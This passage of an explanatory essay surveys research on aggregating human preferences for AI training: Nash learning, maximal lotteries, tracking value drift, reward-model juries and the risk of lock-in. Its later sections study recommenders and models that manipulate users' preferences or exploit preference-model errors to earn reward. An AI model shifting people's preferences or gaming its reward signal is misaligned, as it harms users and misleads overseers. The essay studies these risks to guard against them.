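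The schedule affects which voting rule the model learns. The cyclic part averages out over all opponents, so an answer's r measures how well it does against answers in general, much like a Borda score. If t counts the training rounds, cycles get no weight in the first round and only 42% of their proper weight in the third. A developer who stops after the third round has trained the model to something between Borda and a maximal lottery.

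### Errors in the preference model

The model in training will exploit any mistake in the preference model. *S-SPPO* (2026) finds that self-play breaks down when the preference model confidently favors one of two answers with the same meaning. Suppose people would split evenly between an answer and its paraphrase, but the preference model predicts that 70% would choose the paraphrase. With η = 1, the paraphrase's odds against the original grow by 22% each round. If the paraphrase starts with 1% of their combined probability, it overtakes the original after about 23 rounds, and eventually the model hardly ever uses the original wording. The paper's remedy weakens the training signal for pairs with the same meaning. This should also help with the sensitivity of maximal lotteries to near-duplicates.

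Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, look for the errors directly. They train five preference models on separate sets of prompts and measure how much their predictions disagree. Two language models then play a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The leader writes an answer that should cause little disagreement whatever it is compared with. The follower reads it and writes a second answer to cause as much disagreement as possible. The developer can send these pairs of answers to human labellers and retrain the preference models on their choices.

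Disagreement among the five models is a useful warning that their average prediction may be wrong. When Formenti and colleagues used a language model to supply the "true" preferences, that prediction was wrong on 24.3% of held-out comparisons. The error rate was 8.0% in the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed least and 40.6% in the tenth where they disagreed most. But if all five models have learned the same mistake, such as favouring longer answers, they will agree and the game won't detect it.

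The results of the game itself are more mixed:

| Share of all comparisons | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| High disagreement and wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Wrong | 34.3% | 19.4% |

After training, the two players produce more than twice as many errors that disagreement can flag, but only 30% of their flagged comparisons are errors, compared with about 44% before training. Finding 100 errors would take about 2,300 generated comparisons and 230 human labels with the untrained players, or 1,000 comparisons and 340 labels with the trained ones. Human labels usually cost far more than generated text, so the untrained players look cheaper. The difference is smaller for errors on questions with a clear right answer. The trained players may also find the kinds of errors that a model in training would exploit, but Formenti and colleagues haven't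 yet tested whether correcting them makes the preference model more reliable.

In a more encouraging side result, the judge preferred the leader's answers 54.9% of the time over those of a model trained by Nash learning, although the leader had learned only to avoid disagreement. Steering away from answers that the preference models are unsure about may be worth adding to self-play.

### Using the same rule to compare finished models

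Developers and customers also use comparisons to decide which language model is best. There are only a few dozen candidates, so a linear program can again find the maximal lottery. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* applies this method to public votes on models, including those from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and HUMAINE, a dataset that records voters' demographics. The models with nonzero probability in the lottery form a top tier.

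A lottery based on everyone's votes can serve some groups badly. Suppose voters compare three models, X, Y and Z, and 80% of the voters write in English and the rest in Spanish. By majorities of 80–20, English speakers prefer X to Y, X to Z and Y to Z, while Spanish speakers prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. X then beats both other models in pairwise votes across the whole population, so the maximal lottery always chooses it, even though 80% of Spanish speakers prefer Z to X.

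The paper's remedy is a robust lottery, the one with the best worst-case margin when up to a share ρ of the total weight can move from some groups to others. The analyst chooses ρ between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0, this is the ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1, any group could make up the whole population. In the example, the robust lottery at ρ = 1 chooses X two-thirds of the time and Y one-third. It wins at least 40% of the votes in both groups against any model, whereas X alone wins 20% of Spanish speakers' votes against Z.

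The paper gives a formula for ρ that applies when the only uncertainty comes from sampling. With four groups and 10,000 randomly sampled votes, ρ is about 0.05 at 95% confidence. Someone has to decide whether to set ρ higher than this to protect small groups.

On LMArena, the researchers grouped votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery chose only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the strongest model overall. When they maximized the worst group's result, the lottery also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-back votes, larger values of ρ raised the win rate for the worst-served groups and slightly lowered it for the best-served. The results also became more stable, as the gap between win rates on the original and held-back votes fell from about 6% to 2%.

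For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen language groups favoured different models 42% to 47% of the time. But the language of a prompt is only a rough guide to what its writer wants, and a robust lottery can't protect a group that the data don't identify.

### Costs and current use

Nash learning needs no new kind of human data, but it takes more computing than using a reward model. To compare four answers, a pairwise preference model processes three times as much text as a reward model, and for 16 answers it processes 15 times as much. Huang and colleagues' model removes most of this extra computing. Using five preference models to check for errors adds more. Both approaches also need a lot of computing to generate the answers.

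If people's preferences contain no cycles and the Borda winner is also the Condorcet winner, the extra computing for self-play makes little difference to which answer wins. A developer can check this with little effort by collecting votes on every pair among a handful of answers to each of a sample of prompts, then computing both winners. Where the winners differ, the developer has a reason to use self-play.

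Researchers at Google DeepMind developed Nash learning and co-wrote the colour study, but their experiments don't show how the company trains its products. Lamerton and colleagues say that the leading AI companies align their models to constitutions and specifications that the companies write themselves, and call this an organizational choice, not a technical necessity. A company could combine the two approaches by setting the limits in its own document and using a maximal lottery for the questions the document leaves open.

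## Update the system as values change

A model trained to follow a voting rule reflects the preferences in its training data, but people may later change their minds. In the 60–40 example, if the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B falls from 60% to 49%, B becomes the majority's choice, but a model trained on the old comparisons will still give A. The share can fall because of new evidence, public events or a change in who uses the system, even if the system itself has no influence on people's preferences.

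### Detecting a change

A developer can ask a random sample of users the same question in every period and compare the results. The sample has to be large enough to separate a real fall from chance. Suppose the developer accepts a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and wants to catch a fall from 60% to 49% at least 80% of the time. The number of answers needed in each period is about

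(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.49 × 0.51) / 0.11² ≈ 320

The first two numbers come from the 5% and 80% standards, and 0.11 is the size of the fall. Detecting a fall from 52% to 49% would take about 4,400 answers per period.

Gradual change is easy to miss. If A loses one point a month, a developer who compares each month with the one before would need nearly 38,000 answers a month to notice. Comparing each month with a fixed starting month takes far fewer, because after 11 months the gap has grown to 11 points and 320 answers are enough. A developer who tests many questions will also get false alarms, about ten per round if nobody has changed their mind on two hundred questions, so it makes sense to retest a surprising result with new people before acting on it.

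The pair of answers has to stay the same from one period to the next. Developers often collect comparisons on their latest model's output, and in that case B may start winning only because the new model writes it better. Random inconsistency in people's choices doesn't create a trend if its rate stays constant, but it can hide one. If everyone made the wrong choice 20% of the time, a true fall from 60% to 49% would look like a fall of 6.6 points, and the developer would need about 900 comparisons per period.

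Asking the same people again requires fewer participants than surveying separate samples. If 18% of them switch from A to B and 7% switch from B to A, about 160 people are enough to detect the shift. It also shows whether individuals have changed their minds, whereas results from separate samples can change just because new users have replaced old ones. But a panel recruited two years ago can't represent people who started using the system last month, so the developer also needs some new participants.

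### Discounting old comparisons

Once preferences have changed, the simplest remedy is to give old comparisons less weight in training. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO derives an answer's score from how much more likely the model has become to give it:

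r(answer) = τ × log(current probability / probability in the starting model)

where τ controls how closely training holds the model to its starting point. For each comparison, the penalty is the usual Bradley–Terry one. The new version, non-stationary DPO, multiplies it by a weight that shrinks with age:

total penalty = sum of γ^(T − t − 1) × log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

Here T is the current time step, t is the step in which the person made the comparison, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons, from step T − 1, have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison 20 steps older has a weight of 0.95^20, or about 0.36. As γ approaches 1, the method reduces to ordinary DPO.

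In the earlier example, 100 people all switched from B to A, but 27 of them voted in January, before switching, and 73 voted in December, after switching. With a monthly discount factor of 0.8, the 27 January votes count as only 2.3, and A's share rises from 73% to 97%. This is a clear improvement if everyone has switched, but if the 27 belong to a lasting minority who happened to answer in January, the same weights nearly erase their views. A developer who gives older votes less weight therefore has to survey every group in every period.

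Discounting also takes time to work. Suppose support for A drops suddenly from 60% to 49%, and the developer collects equal amounts of data at every step. After k steps, A's weighted share is

49% + 11% × γ^k

With γ = 0.95, this takes 47 steps to fall below half. With γ = 0.8, it takes 11, but the estimate is less precise because it relies on less data. It is about as precise as an equally weighted average of nine steps, compared with 39 for γ = 0.95.

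Son and colleagues derive a value for γ from the amount of change:

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where B limits the total distance that the true preferences move and d is the number of parameters that describe them. Faster change calls for heavier discounting. For models with linear scores, they prove that the loss in expected reward shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving it takes 16 times as much data, whereas standard methods need four times as much when preferences are fixed. The formula isn't easy to apply, because a developer seldom knows B in advance.

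In a small simulation, preferences changed gradually during the middle third of 100 time steps. Discounted training reached over 80% accuracy for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97. Son and colleagues also tried a sliding window, which gives equal weight to the last few steps and ignores earlier ones. It was about as accurate in the end, but it took longer to train and depended more on choosing a good window length.

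They then trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on several datasets with artificial drift. In one, survey answers moved from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Models trained with discounting predicted more than 60% of the final preferences, compared with about 55% for models trained with ordinary methods. Adding the time step to each prompt hardly helped. In another dataset, the labels switched from one reward model's preferences to another's. The advantage of discounting reached about 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. Without drift, discounted training did as well as ordinary DPO.

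These tests favour discounting, because in each one preferences moved in a single direction and the test measured where they ended up. In one set of experiments, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know. The results show that the method works when recent data are the right data to use, but not how well it would work with real people, whose opinions sometimes change back.

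A single discount factor also treats every subject alike. People may revise their views on chatbots in schools within a year, while hardly anyone changes their mind about cruelty to children. If few comparisons concern cruelty, discounting the old ones reduces the weight of good evidence that is hard to replace. A developer could instead use a separate factor for each topic and lower it only where repeated surveys have found a change.

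### Renewing a jury of reward models

Discounted training changes the language model, so every update requires another round of training. Freedman's jury method changes who judges the model's answers without changing the model. The October 2026 version has three stages.

As in other low-rank reward models, the developer first learns shared basis functions and each person's weights from a large dataset. This stage takes the most resources, but the developer does it only once.

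When a user asks a question, the language model writes several candidate answers. Each juror is a reward model of one person, and it ranks the answers by that person's predicted preferences. A voting rule then picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the outcome. This rule repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place rankings.

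Later, when values may have changed, new participants answer a small selection of the original questions. The developer keeps the basis functions fixed and fits only the new participants' weights, with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the weights could grow without limit, because some set of weights may fit a person's 20 answers perfectly. The new participants then join the pool of jurors.

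Updating a jury this way takes far fewer resources than retraining a language model, and anyone with access to the votes can check how each juror ranked the answers. But the jury can choose only among the candidate answers it receives, so if a language model trained on old preferences never writes the answer people now want, new jurors can't elect it. In the experiments, Freedman prompted a language model for candidates that differed along chosen moral dimensions. A working system would need a method like this for every kind of question.

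### A simulation with three centuries

Nobody has preference data from the future, so Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the past. The basis functions were six moral dimensions: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They come from a questionnaire that psychologists have tested in 25 present-day populations.

Freedman specified three cohorts by hand. The sixteenth-century cohort was 75% traditionalists and 25% reformists, the twentieth-century one was half traditionalists and half liberals, and the twenty-first-century one was 70% progressives and 30% conservatives. Purity, for example, had an average weight of 1.2 among the sixteenth-century traditionalists and −0.6 among the twenty-first-century progressives. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers for the jurors to judge, and two separate instances of the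 model rated each answer on the six dimensions.

Each simulated person made 20 comparisons, with random errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model. The fitted weights ordered 86% to 91% of pairs of new answers the same way as the person's true weights, depending on the cohort. This suggests that people may not need to answer many questions, but the fitting procedure had the exact features of every answer, and the simulated people's preferences depended only on those features.

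Juries of 30 voted on three questions, with ten candidate answers each. Freedman drew every type of jury 200 times and recorded the most frequent winner. These were the results on whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men:

| Jury | Most frequent winner |
|---|---|
| 16th century | No, because God set men over women |
| 20th century | Women have earned the vote through their work in the war |
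| 21st century | Yes, the very same rights, without conditions |
| Mixed, ten from each | The 16th-century winner under plurality and instant runoff; the 20th-century winner under Borda and Copeland |

Across the three questions, all four voting rules agreed in seven of the nine cases with a single-period jury, but in only one of the three with a mixed jury. The choice of rule may therefore matter most during a transition, when a jury includes people with both old and new values. The result also depended on which 30 people were drawn for the jury. On the definition of marriage, the answer that mixed juries chose most often under instant runoff won in only 41% of the 200 draws.

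As Freedman acknowledges, the single-period winners largely follow from the weights chosen by hand. The six dimensions describe values, but moral opinions also depend on beliefs about facts. For example, the twentieth-century jury usually elected the answer that magistrates have a plain duty to punish witches. Few real people in the twentieth century would have agreed, mainly because they no longer believed in witches. A change in such beliefs can look like a change in values, or the model can miss it altogether.

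### How far a jury can fall behind

A developer who recruits new jurors regularly has to decide how long to keep the old ones. Freedman proposes a sliding window, in which the developer recruits N people each period and the jury consists of everyone recruited in the last ω periods. Freedman proves a limit on how much such a jury can differ from the current population.

Doubling all of a juror's weights doesn't change their ranking, so only the direction of the weights matters. We can picture each person as a point on a sphere of radius 1, where people with exactly opposite values are 2 units apart. The distance between two populations is the smallest average distance that people's points would have to move to turn one population into the other. The proof assumes that the population moves by at most δ per period.

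The jury can differ from the current population because of three errors:

- Estimation error is the average distance between a juror's fitted position and their true one.
- Sampling error is the distance between the jurors' true positions and the average population over the window, which a limited number of jurors can't match exactly.
- Staleness is the distance between the average population over the window and the population today.

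A direct route is never longer than a detour, so the total distance is at most the sum of the three. The staleness part is easy to calculate. Jurors recruited j periods ago came from a population at most jδ away from today's, and j runs from 0 to ω − 1 with equal numbers of jurors. The average is

(0 + δ + 2δ + … + (ω − 1)δ) / ω = (ω − 1)δ / 2

With δ = 0.02, a window of 12 periods gives a staleness of at most 0.11, and a window of three periods gives at most 0.02.

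A shorter window contains fewer jurors, which increases the sampling error, but only slowly. With six basis functions, halving the error would take more than 32 times as many jurors at the rate Freedman expects. Cutting the window from 12 periods to three would therefore raise the error by less than a third.

The estimation error may well be the largest. If differences between answers pointed equally in all directions, a ranking agreement of 90% would mean the fitted weights were off by about 18 degrees on average, a distance of about 0.31. Asking each juror more questions might then help more than shortening the window. But some of these errors would cancel out in a vote, so the bound probably overstates their effect.

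### What the bound leaves out

A jury can be close to the population and still elect the wrong answer. Suppose people choose between two answers, A and B, whose supporters are at opposite points of the sphere. A starts with 60% support and loses one percentage point per period. Each period, 1% of people move a distance of 2, so δ is 0.02. By the twelfth period, support for A has fallen to 49%.

| Periods in the window | Staleness | Expected support for A in the jury |
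|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.11 | 54.5% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 49% |

The jury with the longest window will usually choose A, even though most people now prefer B. With a three-period window, the vote is a toss-up. A jury drawn only from the latest period has the right share of B supporters on average, but if it has 30 members, chance shifts that share by about 9 percentage points either way. No choice of window solves this problem when the majority is so narrow. The developer should either use thousands of jurors or admit that the vote is too close to call.

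The bound also leaves out values that the fixed basis functions can't express, because it defines a juror's true position as the best approximation these functions allow. If people begin to care about how much electricity AI systems use, and no basis function measures that, their points on the sphere may not move at all. The bound would then give a small distance even though the jury ignored a concern that most people share. New participants might not be able to express it either, since they answer questions from the original dataset.

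As with a single user, repeated questions can reveal this failure. If the jury's models predict new participants' choices less well each year, but people answer repeated questions as consistently as before, the basis functions are probably out of date. Learning new ones means repeating the expensive first stage with new questions, which the developer could find by asking people what the existing answers fail to address.

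### Retraining without forgetting

Another approach, continual alignment, retrains the language model in stages as preferences change. The difficulty is that new training can damage behaviour that people still want. A model that learns a more relaxed tone may also become worse at refusing dangerous requests. According to Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, methods of this kind can be described roughly as minimizing

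penalty on new preferences + λ × distance from the model's earlier behaviour

and some of them add a memory of earlier preferences. CPPO, for example, changes the weights of training examples to balance improvement against stability, while LifeAlign condenses preferences from earlier stages so that it can draw on them later.

The second part of this formula preserves the model's old habits, whether they are good or bad. Suppose that A used to score 1 higher than B, and that new comparisons put it 1 lower. If both parts are squared differences and λ = 1, the model gives the two answers the same score. That is reasonable if the new data are unreliable, but if people have really changed their minds, the remaining influence of the old preference is an error.

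Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish forgetting, in which a model loses behaviour it should have kept, from conflict between old and new norms. Most existing methods address only forgetting, and no widely used benchmark tests for conflict. The researchers suggest putting safety constraints in a frozen part of the network and other preferences in small modules that developers can update. Freezing seems sensible for a few widely supported constraints, such as refusing to help with poisoning. But as developers freeze more, the system will keep more of today's opinions after the people who held them are gone.

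### Switching between ready-made policies

*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing most of the training in advance. Its method uses multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps aims such as humour, helpfulness and harmlessness separate instead of adding them into one reward. Training produces a range of policies, each best for a different balance of the aims. The system starts a new user on a default policy, watches how they react, and switches if the reaction suggests a poor fit. It can also move in small steps to neighbouring policies, which users may find less jarring but which takes longer after a large change in their preferences.

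Switching is quick because it requires no retraining, and the system can store a different policy for each user. Switching has the same weakness as the jury's fixed basis functions, since no policy can balance an aim missing from training. The system also always lags behind the user, as Harland and colleagues acknowledge, so it may do some harm before it adjusts.

The larger problem is that the feedback is ambiguous. Harland and colleagues want to use informal signals, such as facial expressions, to save people the effort of giving ratings. But a person may frown because a medical answer is bad news, not because the answer is bad. A system that changed its policy after every frown would learn to avoid giving bad news. The paper presents no experiments, so nobody yet knows how well a system could distinguish these two reactions.

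### Predicting moral change

All these methods respond only after people's values have changed. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this isn't enough, because a system that only follows current values reinforces them, including any that later generations will regard as terrible mistakes. An AI system that followed majority opinion in a slave-owning society would have defended slavery. The paper proposes that systems learn how moral views have changed and anticipate how they will change next.

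To make this testable, they collected 38 gigabytes of historical texts, almost all in English, dating from 1221 to 2022. They fine-tuned versions of the Llama 3 language model on texts from each of nine centuries to stand in for the people of that century. One task is to follow these models' values from century to century, and another is to predict the values of later centuries. A third covers AI's influence on people's values.

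Qiu and colleagues compared two strategies. The first simply retrains on each new century's preferences. The second extrapolates: it continues the trend in past labels and trains on the predicted ones. On the prediction task, with a higher score being better, the best results were:

| Training method | Following | Extrapolating |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 23.3 | 29.5 |
| DPO | 31.7 | 31.3 |

Extrapolation helped with RLHF, but the best overall score came from following with DPO, even though the task was designed to reward prediction. Some RLHF runs scored very badly, probably because training had damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, so the RLHF results are hard to interpret. Qiu and colleagues call their findings exploratory and found that their historical models reproduce real historical trends only to a limited extent.

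The method also counts closeness to later centuries as progress, which makes later values better by definition, and better models would not fix this. Values can improve, as they did with abolition, but they can also get worse, and a system trained this way would anticipate a decline as readily as an improvement. Acting on predictions can also override the people the system serves today. If support for A falls from 60% to 55% in one period, a linear forecast puts it at 45% two periods later. A system that acted on this forecast would switch to B while most people still preferred A. It seems safer to use such forecasts to decide which questions to ask people next.

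### Which changes should count

Once a developer has established that people's answers have changed, an AI system could follow the latest preferences, the earlier ones or some combination. Keswani and colleagues argue that the choice depends on why people changed. A system should follow changes that come from reflection or experience, but not those that come from tiredness or distraction. In the kidney study, some participants came to rely on fewer facts. Their early answers are the better guide if they were tired, but their late answers are better if they had worked out what mattered to them.

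Giving recent answers more weight suits a real change of mind, while training methods that tolerate noise suit random variation. Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons, to find out which applies.

The argument for following people's latest values is that they are entitled to change their minds without justifying it to a developer. A developer who overrules someone's current view because it isn't reflective enough can easily mistake agreement with their own views for reflection. But people often regret decisions they made in anger or after reading something false, and many would want a system to help them act on their considered views.

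A developer can reduce this conflict by letting people reflect for themselves. For an important question, the developer could show participants the strongest arguments on each side, wait a week, and ask again. The developer could then show them both answers and ask which they stand by. The result still depends on who picks the arguments, so people from opposing sides should approve them.

A third option is to average values over time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a rational choice should give some weight to the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. Averaging is sensible for tastes that go back and forth, such as how spicy someone likes their food, but it works badly for commitments. Someone who became a vegetarian in June would not regard a weekly steak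 as a fair compromise with their values in May. Averaging a whole population's values over decades would also count the values of people who have since died.

In most everyday uses, the best default is probably people's latest stable answer, meaning one that they repeat after some weeks and that doesn't depend on one wording or one day's news. The case for requiring reflection is stronger when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, as with rules about who gets a kidney.

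### The risk of locking in old values

A system that responds too slowly may hold its users back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and stays that way. Freedman imagines that the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which set out to create artificial intelligence, had succeeded. If people had relied on the result as widely as they rely on chatbots now, the opinions of the 1950s on women, race and sexuality would have shaped advice and decisions ever since.

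Tomašev and colleagues model how this could happen. In their model, changing circumstances determine which values serve people best, and people gradually learn them. Each person has an AI assistant that keeps a picture of their values and updates it at a learning rate λ. If the person's values move at a steady speed v, the picture settles at a distance behind them of

v / λ

because the picture moves by λ times the gap at each step, and it keeps pace only when that equals v. With v = 0.002 and λ = 0.1, the gap is 0.02. Doubling the learning rate halves it.

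The assistant also pulls the person towards its outdated picture, with a strength α. If people learn from their circumstances at a rate w, their own distance behind the best values becomes

(α + λ)v / (λw)

With the paper's default settings of α = 0.1 and w = 0.05, a small error in the assistant's picture doubles the person's own delay, from 0.04 without an assistant to 0.08.

In one simulation, circumstances changed suddenly and greatly. People whose assistants influenced them weakly (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those whose assistants influenced them strongly (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted. The strongly influenced people kept using their assistants because the assistants still matched their outdated values, so user satisfaction is a poor way to detect lock-in. In further simulations, faster learning by the assistant greatly reduced the delay in recovery.

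The model assumes an answer to the moral question, namely that circumstances determine which values are best and that adapting to them is good. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not making an ethical claim, and that resisting social pressure is sometimes a moral duty. If a dictatorship changed which beliefs were advantageous, resistance would be poor adaptation under the same equations. The model does support the narrower conclusion that an assistant which influences people should keep its picture of them up to date, because people partly take on its errors.

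### The risk of following a temporary swing

A system that responds too quickly can change its behaviour because of a temporary shift in opinion. Suppose 40% of people normally want a chatbot to help users report suspicious neighbours to the police. After a terrorist attack, support rises to 60% for three months and then returns to 40%. With a monthly discount factor of 0.6, the weighted share reaches 56% by the end of the third month, so the system changes its behaviour just before people change back. With a factor of 0.8, the share peaks at 49.8% and the system doesn't change.

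The slower setting also delays the response to lasting changes. If support had stayed at 60%, the system with a factor of 0.8 would not have followed until the fourth month. A temporary swing and a lasting change produce the same data during the first three months, so any rule that ignores every three-month swing must also ignore the first three months of every lasting change.

The right delay therefore depends on which error does more harm. A chatbot can follow changes in taste about jokes or formality within days, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct. Before a system drops a protection for a minority, a developer should probably require a clear majority in several consecutive surveys, much as amending many constitutions takes more than one vote. Keeping the previous model or jury in storage also helps, because if people return to their earlier view, the developer can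 restore it within a day instead of waiting for new data to outweigh the old.

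## Keep the system from changing the preferences it measures

A system that keeps up with its users' changing values may have caused some of the changes itself. Training rewards a recommender in the same way for finding items people like better and for getting people to like the items it already shows. Giving old comparisons less weight makes the system's influence harder to notice, because they may be the only record of what people wanted before it.

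### Whose preferences count when they change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover this problem. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, a system takes an action in some state of the world. The action determines how likely each possible next state is, and one fixed function gives the reward. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. It has five parts:

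- the possible states of the world, s
- the possible cognitive states, θ
- the actions the system can take, a
- the chance T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that an action leads to a particular new state of the world and of the person
- a separate reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state

An action can therefore change the person as well as the world, and the person may judge the same action differently before and after it. The model doesn't specify which judgment counts, so the developer has to decide.

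Suppose a recommender can show a user either news or clickbait on each of five days. At first, the user values news at 1.0 a day and clickbait at only 0.4. But one day of clickbait changes the user's preferences, and from then on they value clickbait at 1.2 a day and news still at 1.0.

| Preferences that count | News every day | Clickbait every day |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at the time ("real-time") | 5.0 | 0.4 + 4 × 1.2 = 5.2 |
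| Initial | 5.0 | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 |
| Final | 5.0 | 5 × 1.2 = 6.0 |

Clickbait wins in two of the three rows, although the user didn't want it at the start. Holding a vote among the user's five daily selves wouldn't settle the question, because the recommender's own actions determine who the voters are. If it shows clickbait, four of the five prefer clickbait, and if it shows news, all five prefer news.

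Each of the three rows resembles an existing training method. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement roughly maximize real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF is closer to using final preferences, because labellers judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. A developer who learns a person's reward model once and then trains against it uses initial preferences.

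Initial preferences give the better result in this example, but they can also trap people. In one of the paper's cases, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob is already one when the developer records his preferences, the policy that best satisfies them is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back if he loses interest. In another case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and keeps encouraging him even though he hates being one.

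Carroll and colleagues compare five more objectives. The choices below assume that the user would not have changed without the recommender.

| Objective | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by the preferences the user would have had without the system | News | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Maximize real-time reward without altering how preferences develop | News | May rule out nearly everything useful |
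| Maximize only the next step's reward | News | Ignores delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Judge by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to pick the correct set |
| Require that every version of the person does at least as well as without the system ("ParetoUD") | Depends on the alternative | Often allows only inaction |

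The last objective also requires that no other permitted policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. If the alternative to the recommender is no feed, worth 0, both news and clickbait meet these conditions, because the original user prefers news and the changed user prefers clickbait. If the alternative is a newspaper worth 1.0 a day, clickbait fails because it gives the original user 2.0 instead of 5.0. The result depends on what the developer assumes people would do without the system.

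### Shorter planning horizons

In the example, showing clickbait instead of news lowers the recommender's reward by 0.6 on the first day and raises it by 0.2 on each later day. The total rewards are equal after four days, so a system that plans three days ahead will stay with news. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases where a system can permanently replace one set of preferences with another. A system that maximizes real-time reward will make the replacement if the long-run average reward is higher afterward and the system plans far enough ahead.

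A short horizon also prevents influence that takes many steps, such as gradually changing someone's politics. But it can make the system overlook the later harm from influence that is rewarded immediately. Suppose instead that clickbait is worth 1.2 on the first day and then makes the user distrust the feed, so that everything in it is worth 0.5 from then on. A system that plans one day ahead starts with clickbait, though the total over five days is then only 3.2, compared with 5.0 for news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A developer would have to know which kind of influence is more likely before choosing a horizon, and a real feed probably allows both.

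If we score content by the user's final preferences, even a one-day horizon fails in the original example. The user judges the first day's clickbait after it has changed their preferences, so the clickbait scores 1.2 and news scores 1.0.

### Estimating and penalizing shifts in recommenders

An earlier paper tried to predict induced preference shifts before a recommender goes live. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, score items as Bayesian Personalized Ranking does, by multiplying a user's numbers by an item's. Their user model needs only logs of what people saw and what they chose:

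1. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the user's current preferences.
2. An assumed choice rule turns the estimate into a probability for each item in the next list. Training adjusts the network so that the item the user really chose becomes more probable.
3. To test a new recommender, the developer lets it produce a list, draws a simulated choice, adds both to the history and repeats.

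The choice rule is needed because people can choose only from the options they see. If someone picks a horror film from a list of nine horror films and one comedy, that choice is weak evidence that they like horror.

The method then compares the predicted shifts with "safe shifts", which are changes the developer is willing to trust. The researchers used two baselines. One assumes that the user's initial preferences stay as they are. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, is how preferences would develop if the recommender showed random items. Training maximizes

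value by current preferences + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by natural preferences

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. In the five-day example, with ν₁ = 1 and no third term, news scores 10.0 and clickbait 7.2. A weight of 0.07 would already be enough to make news win.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose preferences gradually moved towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. All three terms had equal weight, and each number below is a total over ten steps.

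| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty earned the most engagement by shifting users' preferences into one region, where their choices were more predictable and they were easier to please. By their original standards, what they consumed there was worth nothing. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30%, a loss that a company would notice. The penalized recommender did best on the second and third measures, as expected, because it had trained on them.

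These results relied on full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the researchers trained and evaluated recommenders with the learned user model instead, the penalized recommender still ranked above the unpenalized one, but the model overestimated the unpenalized one. Judged by natural preferences, its predicted value was +1.48 and its true value was −1.83. For the penalized recommender, the prediction was almost exact (4.41 against 4.43). This may be because the logs contained few users whom a recommender had pushed that far. If so, real logs could have the same gap, and the model would be least reliable for harmful recommenders, which developers most need to detect.

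Validation is much harder with real users because nobody can observe their preferences directly. A developer can check whether the model predicts people's choices, and in the simulations a worse choice rule predicted them less accurately. But good predictions don't prove that the model has separated what people want from what the feed offers them. Measuring natural shifts would require showing some people random items for months, and many of them would leave. A random feed isn't neutral either, because if 70% of the catalogue is gossip, so is 70% of the feed. The researchers also built their simulation so that manipulation would benefit the recommender, so it can't show how often real recommenders shift preferences this way.

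A deeper problem is that the penalty can also block beneficial changes in preference. Spanish lessons might be dull on the first day (0.4) and enjoyable once the user has learned a little (1.2). These values are the same as in the clickbait example, so a penalty strong enough to block the clickbait also blocks the lessons.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

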